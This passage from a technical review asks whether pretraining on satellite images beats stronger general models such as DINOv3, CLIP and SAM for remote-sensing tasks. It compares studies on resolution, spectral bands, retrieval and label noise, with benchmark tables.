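The computing needed to adapt SAM varies widely. Yao and colleagues trained RemoteSAM on eight RTX 4090 consumer graphics cards, making 40 passes through the data. RSPrompter with the largest SAM encoder took 200 to 500 passes on A100 cards. With the smallest encoder, which has about a seventh of the parameters, it reached a mask AP of 65.7 on NWPU VHR-10, less than 2 points below its score with the largest. Kazakov and colleagues had a grant of 32,000 A100 hours for their whole study, so a single LoRA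 run would need far less.

An adapted SAM also still needs a lot of compute to run. RSPrompter's mask decoder has only 4.1 million parameters, but it has to run once for every object, so an image with 100 ships needs 100 runs. A U-Net labels all the pixels at once. For mapping a whole country, a U-Net may be the better choice even if it is a few points less accurate.

Tuning can also make a model less flexible about prompts. Blushtein-Livnon and colleagues found that SAM 3 did worse when its prompts differed from those used in training, probably because a model tuned with boxes comes to rely on them. The avalanche team kept SAM's prompts so that an expert could correct its masks. If the image encoder stays frozen, as in RSPrompter, a user can keep the original decoder, which takes about 16 MB, alongside the tuned one and run both on the same image features.

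The ability to find new kinds of object by name is harder to preserve. The original SAM doesn't name the objects it segments, and RSPrompter can name only the classes it trained on. Huang, He and Wen (2025), in *ZoRI*, point out this limit and warn that fine-tuning CLIP's image encoder directly makes it overfit to the classes in the training data. Their method freezes the feature channels that best separate the classes and trains only the rest.

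SAM 3 could lose more abilities through fine-tuning, because it accepts any short phrase as a prompt. Kazakov and colleagues didn't test whether their tuned models could still find objects outside the training classes. This is worth checking because CLIP's performance dropped sharply after training on BigEarthNet.

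## Does pretraining on satellite images beat a stronger general model?

For ordinary colour images, pretraining on satellite images usually doesn't beat a strong general model. The clearest exception is estimating tree height. Models that accept infrared bands also lead on some tasks, though the extra bands seem to matter more than the satellite pretraining.

The best evidence comes from image encoders trained without text, because their errors can't come from a poor match between images and words. Self-supervised training uses only unlabeled images, teaching the encoder, for example, to give two crops of the same image similar embeddings or to fill in hidden patches. Researchers usually test the frozen encoder with a linear probe or a small trained decoder.

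### DINOv3 on web and satellite images

In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a self-supervised Vision Transformer with 7 billion parameters twice, once on 1.7 billion web images and once on 493 million satellite images at 0.6 m per pixel. They compared the two versions on GEO-Bench, which has six classification and six segmentation tasks, and on several larger datasets. They kept both encoders frozen. The inputs were colour images only, except in a tree-height test from France, which added an infrared band.

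| Test | Web version | Satellite version |
|---|---|---|
| GEO-Bench classification, average | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| GEO-Bench segmentation, average | 75.9 | 75.0 |
| LoveDA, land cover (mIoU) | 56.2 | 55.3 |
| iSAID, object classes (mIoU) | 71.4 | 64.8 |
| DIOR, object detection (mAP) | 80.5 | 76.6 |
| Tree height in France (average error in metres, lower is better) | 2.17 | 2.02 |

The web version did better on five of the six classification tasks, but the satellite version led by 4.4 points on the sixth, identifying causes of deforestation, which accounts for the near tie. Both versions also averaged higher than DOFA and Prithvi, two satellite models that used all the optical bands and had their weights fine-tuned for each task.

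Siméoni and colleagues tested tree height estimation on five test sets, and the satellite version had 4 to 11% lower error on each. They suggest that learning how a particular sensor records light matters more for measuring a physical quantity than for identifying what an image shows. The French test images come from different satellites than the training images, so the advantage isn't limited to one sensor, although the team resized them to match the training resolution.

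This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using satellite images instead of web images. The web version trained for a million steps, while the satellite version trained for about 118,000 on fewer images. The web collection probably also contains some overhead images. If they were as common as in LAION-2B, there would be about half a million, but Meta selected its images differently. The results show that a web-trained encoder can be good enough for satellite images, but a longer satellite run might have done better.

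### Five matched pairs

The 7-billion-parameter model is too large for many users, so Meta also trained smaller networks to imitate it. In *Satellite Pretraining Is Not One Thing* (November 2026), Agrawal, Sathish and Nambiar compared the ViT-L versions as one of five matched pairs. Each pair has a satellite-trained encoder and a general one with the same design and training objective. The researchers trained linear probes on 10% of each dataset's images and tested them on the rest. The table gives the satellite encoder's accuracy minus the general encoder's, in percentage points. It leaves out two RemoteCLIP results because that model had trained on the datasets involved.

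| Satellite encoder | General encoder | PatternNet | RSICD | EuroSAT | UC Merced | RESISC45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SatDINO | DINO | +0.3 | +1.9 | +0.1 | +0.8 | +1.7 |
| Scale-MAE | MAE | +0.1 | +4.7 | +0.8 | −2.2 | +1.9 |
| RemoteCLIP | CLIP | +0.4 | – | +1.5 | – | +1.7 |
| SatMAE | MAE | −2.0 | −2.6 | −1.2 | −8.8 | −6.5 |
| DINOv3, satellite | DINOv3, web | −1.9 | −13.3 | −1.6 | −22.5 | −12.4 |

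Satellite training helped three encoders slightly and hurt two, one of them badly. The most useful comparison is between Scale-MAE and SatMAE, which were both trained to fill in hidden patches of the same satellite images. Scale-MAE also takes the image's scale into account and reconstructs the image at several scales. It mostly did better than the general MAE, while SatMAE did worse than the general MAE on every dataset, so the training method evidently matters as much as the choice of images.

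The web-trained DINOv3 ranked first of 14 encoders when results were averaged over three datasets and three kinds of test. SatDINO, which was trained on satellite images, came a close second with fewer than a third of the parameters. A satellite-trained encoder can therefore be very good, but training on satellite images is a poor predictor of quality.

### Why did the satellite DINOv3 do so badly?

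Agrawal and colleagues checked whether they had used the wrong feature. They had used the embedding that summarises the whole image, which a Vision Transformer usually produces in addition to one embedding for each patch. On UC Merced, switching to the average of the patch embeddings raised the satellite version's accuracy from 72.7% to 84.9%, while the web version stayed at 95.2%. The choice of feature explains just over half of the gap on this dataset. Changing how the software normalised the images' colours made little difference.

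The rest of the gap seems to come mainly from small man-made structures. On RESISC45, the satellite version lost 33 to 35 points on basketball courts, palaces and tennis courts, but gained 6 on mountains. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the resolution of its training images may be responsible, but they didn't test this. Such structures are invisible in EuroSAT's 10 m pixels, and the gap on EuroSAT was only 1.6 points, close to the 2.2 points between the two large versions on GEO-Bench.

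The gap was much larger with few labels. On UC Merced, the satellite version trailed by 46 points when trained on one labelled image per class and by 8 points when trained on half the dataset.

*geo-eval-harness* (2026), however, reports that the same satellite ViT-L was the best colour-only model on average over four datasets, including EuroSAT and a deforestation dataset. Its weakness therefore appears limited to certain tasks, such as classifying sharp scenes from a few labels.

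### What happens at lower resolution?

Vanyan, Barseghyan and colleagues (2025), in *Do Satellite Tasks Need Special Pretraining?*, used a cleaner control. They compared two ViT-B versions of iBOT, a self-supervised encoder. They took one already trained on ImageNet, which contains little or no satellite imagery, and trained the other on MillionAID, a collection of overhead images roughly as large as ImageNet.

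People often label sharp images and then apply the model to coarser ones, so the team also tested on degraded images. They shrank each test image to a half, a quarter or an eighth of its width and enlarged it again, which keeps the number of pixels but removes detail. The table gives the accuracy of linear probes trained on the sharp images.

| Dataset | Pretraining images | Full resolution | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
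|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RESISC45 | ImageNet | 91.7 | 89.3 | 74.3 | 40.2 |
| RESISC45 | MillionAID | 94.6 | 92.2 | 66.5 | 25.1 |
| UC Merced | ImageNet | 98.0 | 97.9 | 91.8 | 61.4 |
| UC Merced | MillionAID | 99.5 | 99.2 | 75.7 | 31.3 |

Vanyan and colleagues conclude that satellite pretraining brings no consistent benefit. That is true overall, but in these probes the effect depended on resolution. Satellite pretraining helped by 1.3 to 2.9 points at full and half resolution and hurt by 8 to 30 points at lower resolutions, perhaps because the satellite version relied more on fine detail. The lead at full resolution disappeared when the team fine-tuned the whole network instead of training a probe.

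They also tested change detection, where the model compares two images of the same place taken at different times. On one dataset, the two versions performed equally well at full and half resolution, but at quarter resolution the results varied too much between runs to show which was better. On the other dataset, the satellite version scored about 2 points higher on the lower-resolution images.

Adding shrunken images to the fine-tuning data helped far more than either choice of pretraining. On UC Merced, it raised the satellite-pretrained version's accuracy at an eighth of the resolution from 46% to 92%. This takes almost no extra work, so for a user who expects coarser images, it is worth trying before looking for a special encoder. However, a shrunken aerial photograph only imitates a coarse satellite image, and the study covers only small networks.

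### Searching for similar images

Retrieval tests an encoder without training a classifier. The user supplies an image, and the software searches a collection for the most similar ones. *Rethinking Electro-Optical Vision Foundation Models for Remote Sensing Retrieval* (Park, Seo and Choi, May 2026) compared encoders this way. The table gives F1 scores. Its first two rows show the best score among eight satellite models on each dataset.

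| Encoder | BigEarthNet, radar | BigEarthNet, optical | fMoW, colour | fMoW, Sentinel-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best satellite model, trained on the same dataset | 76.4 | 78.7 | 73.5 | 75.9 |
| Best satellite model, trained on the other datasets | 58.4 | 60.4 | 57.8 | 59.7 |
| DINOv3, web | 62.5 | 67.4 | 78.6 | 71.4 |
| DINOv3, satellite | 62.0 | 68.1 | 50.3 | 66.8 |

Satellite models did well when tested on a dataset they had trained on, but their best score was 16 to 18 points lower when they had trained only on other datasets. The web-trained DINOv3 beat all of them in the second case, which is more realistic for a new region or sensor. The satellite DINOv3 fell 28 points behind on fMoW's sharp colour images, consistent with its poor results on sharp scenes in the matched-pair study.

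The exact figures warrant some caution because Park and colleagues write that their DINOv3 was trained on ImageNet, which doesn't match Meta's description of the model. They also don't explain how encoders built for three colour channels handled the radar images.

### Giving DINOv3 words

Meta also trained a text encoder to match the web-trained DINOv3 ViT-L. The pair labels ImageNet photographs zero-shot with 82.3% accuracy, against 76.6% for CLIP in the same comparison. It can be used to test whether a stronger general model also matches overhead images with words.

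On its own, it doesn't do so well. Faulkenberry and Prasad (2026), in *DINO Soars*, used it to draw class maps of four overhead datasets by comparing each patch with the class names, and it averaged 28.8 mIoU. They then built CAFe-DINO, which works in four steps:

1. DINOv3 compares every patch with every class name, which gives one rough similarity map per class.
2. A small network cleans up each map, using neighbouring patches and the maps of the other classes.
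3. An existing tool called AnyUp enlarges the maps, following the edges in the original image.
4. Each pixel gets the class with the highest score.

CAFe-DINO's small network was trained on ordinary photographs from COCO-Stuff, using 41 classes that can also occur in overhead images, such as "road" and "roof". The average rose to 56.5 mIoU without any satellite training. SegEarth-OV, the earlier CLIP-based method, averaged 42.1 on the same datasets. (The paper gives 48.0, but that doesn't match the average of its four scores for the method.) These scores exclude the background class. Including it lowers CAFe-DINO's score to 45.4.

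Part of the gain came from also adjusting the last two blocks of the image encoder, again on photographs. With both encoders frozen, the average was 44.6, still 16 points above the plain text match. The features learned from web images must therefore contain most of what the method needs, and the weak part is again matching them to text.

CAFe-DINO has trouble distinguishing types of land cover that differ only in texture. Its maps for "grass" and "cropland" were almost identical in OpenEarthMap, a global land-cover dataset. Faulkenberry and Prasad suspect that models don't learn this distinction from web photographs. In one of their examples, two methods trained on satellite images avoided the mistake, which is weak evidence that satellite training helps here.

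### When do extra bands help?

The best argument for specialised models is that a colour-only encoder can't use infrared or radar. On four datasets, the OlmoEarth satellite model averaged 78.4 when given every band, while the best colour-only model, the satellite DINOv3, averaged 75.8. Adding the bands to a general model is less reliable. *geo-eval-harness* reports that 49 of 53 general models did worse when given all bands through an adapted input layer, with a median loss of 2 points.

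In *GeoCrossBench*, Tamazyan, Vanyan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned whole networks and found smaller differences. They tested 13 small models, eight of them made for satellite data, on ten datasets that combine Sentinel-2 with radar. The table gives average scores for some of the strongest models when trained and tested on the same bands.

| Model | Pretraining | Colour only | Ten optical bands |
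|---|---|---|---|
| DOFA | satellite | 59.6 | 63.0 |
| TerraFM | satellite | 55.6 | 61.5 |
| Panopticon | satellite | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| DINOv2 | web | 60.5 | 61.5 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 57.6 | 60.4 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 59.6 | 59.4 |

DOFA gained 3.3 points from the extra bands, while DINOv2 gained 0.9. Even so, DOFA's final lead was only 1.5 points, about as large as its variation between runs.

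The benchmark's main purpose is to test models on bands that were missing when they were fine-tuned, as happens when a new satellite replaces an old one. No model handled this well. When training and test bands didn't overlap, Panopticon with its encoder frozen had the best average, 22.8, and the frozen DINOv2 averaged 21.7. On one 17-class dataset, probes trained on optical images and tested on radar images mostly scored near the 6% expected from guessing. Training the probes on labelled radar images raised the best satellite models to about 35%, so the radar images do contain usable information. But Tamazyan and colleagues found that satellite pretraining doesn't yet let models apply what they learn from optical images to radar.

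### Is it the bands or the pretraining?

*Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models under Calibrated Label Errors* (Saif, Rahman and colleagues, November 2026) helps separate the effect of pretraining on satellite images from that of a stronger model. It compares nine encoders fine-tuned to label pixels. The table gives their mIoU with correct labels for burned land at 30 m per pixel and for land cover in French aerial images at 0.2 m.

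| Encoder | Pretraining | Burned land, 30 m | Land cover, 0.2 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prithvi | satellite, several bands | 88.6 | 39.4 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 88.3 | 44.5 |
| ResNet-50 | Sentinel-2 | 88.2 | 42.5 |
| TerraMind | satellite, several bands | 86.3 | 40.5 |
| DOFA | satellite, several bands | 85.5 | 47.5 |
| DINOv3 | web | 81.8 | 50.7 |
| DINOv3 | satellite, colour only | 77.0 | 52.4 |

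The multispectral models beat both DINOv3 versions on burned land, but so did a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet photographs. That network received all the dataset's bands through an adapted first layer, and pretraining it on Sentinel-2 images instead of photographs made no difference. The advantage on burned land therefore probably comes from the infrared bands, which respond strongly to the loss of vegetation. On the sharp aerial images, where shape and texture matter more, both DINOv3 versions beat all the multispectral models.

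Saif and colleagues mainly tested how much accuracy an encoder loses when its training labels are wrong. They shifted the labels, made them coarser, distorted their outlines or left objects out. At the same learning rate, the losses of the two DINOv3 versions differed by less than 3 points on eight of nine datasets. Three points is a generous margin, since the average loss on the French images was 4.7. With a stricter margin of a fifth of the average loss, they were equivalent on four of the nine. Even so, satellite pretraining gave no clear protection against bad labels.

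The case for specialised models is weaker for images with coarse pixels than for images with extra spectral bands. On EuroSAT, at 10 m per pixel, the web-trained DINOv3 led in both comparisons, and iBOT trained on ImageNet was more robust to lost detail than iBOT trained on satellite images.

Time series are harder to judge because most of these tests use single images and the change-detection tests use only pairs. Crops that look alike in June may look different in August, so images from many dates contain information that a single image lacks. In the 2023 test of SAM, a network that combined several dates outlined fields better than a U-Net with one image. *GEO-Bench-2* (2025) lists changes over time and extra bands among the features of satellite data that future models should exploit.

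### What this means for CLIP and SAM

The results for encoders without text make it unlikely that features learned from web photographs are generally inadequate for colour satellite images, but they don't fully rule out a problem with CLIP's own features. The next table compares three ViT-L encoders from the matched-pair study. The nearest-neighbour test labels each image using the 20 labelled images most similar to it, so it depends more than a probe does on how well the embeddings are already grouped.

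| Encoder | EuroSAT, probe | EuroSAT, nearest neighbours | RESISC45, probe | RESISC45, nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 93.5 | 81.4 | 91.3 | 85.4 |
| RemoteCLIP | 94.9 | 88.0 | 93.0 | 90.3 |
| DINOv3, web | 95.9 | 92.0 | 92.1 | 87.0 |

On EuroSAT, CLIP's embeddings are clearly less well grouped than DINOv3's, which fits earlier signs that CLIP's image features are weakest on coarse images. DINOv3, the stronger general encoder, improved on CLIP more than RemoteCLIP's satellite training did. But on RESISC45, RemoteCLIP was the best of the three.

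Good image features aren't enough for accurate zero-shot classification. RemoteCLIP beat CLIP on EuroSAT in both of these tests, yet its zero-shot accuracy there was 20 points lower in the comparison by Baltzi and colleagues. Its satellite training improved the image features but worsened their match with EuroSAT's class names, which neither test measures. Replacing CLIP's image encoder with DINOv3 would likewise help a user who has labelled images, but a user who wants to type in class names would still depend on how well the image features match the text.

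For SAM, the most relevant results are the web-trained DINOv3's leads on iSAID and DIOR, which suggest that training on photographs can produce the features needed to find and outline objects from above. But the team trained a decoder on each dataset's labels, so the scores don't measure how well the model would work from a single click or an object's name. Saif and colleagues also attached SAM's mask decoder to five other encoders and trained it without prompts. Starting the decoder from SAM's released weights gave lower average scores than training it from scratch, 78.1 against 83.9 on burned land and 42.9 against 44.8 on the aerial images. SAM's ability to outline objects evidently depends on its own encoder and prompts, so a better encoder can't simply replace the original.
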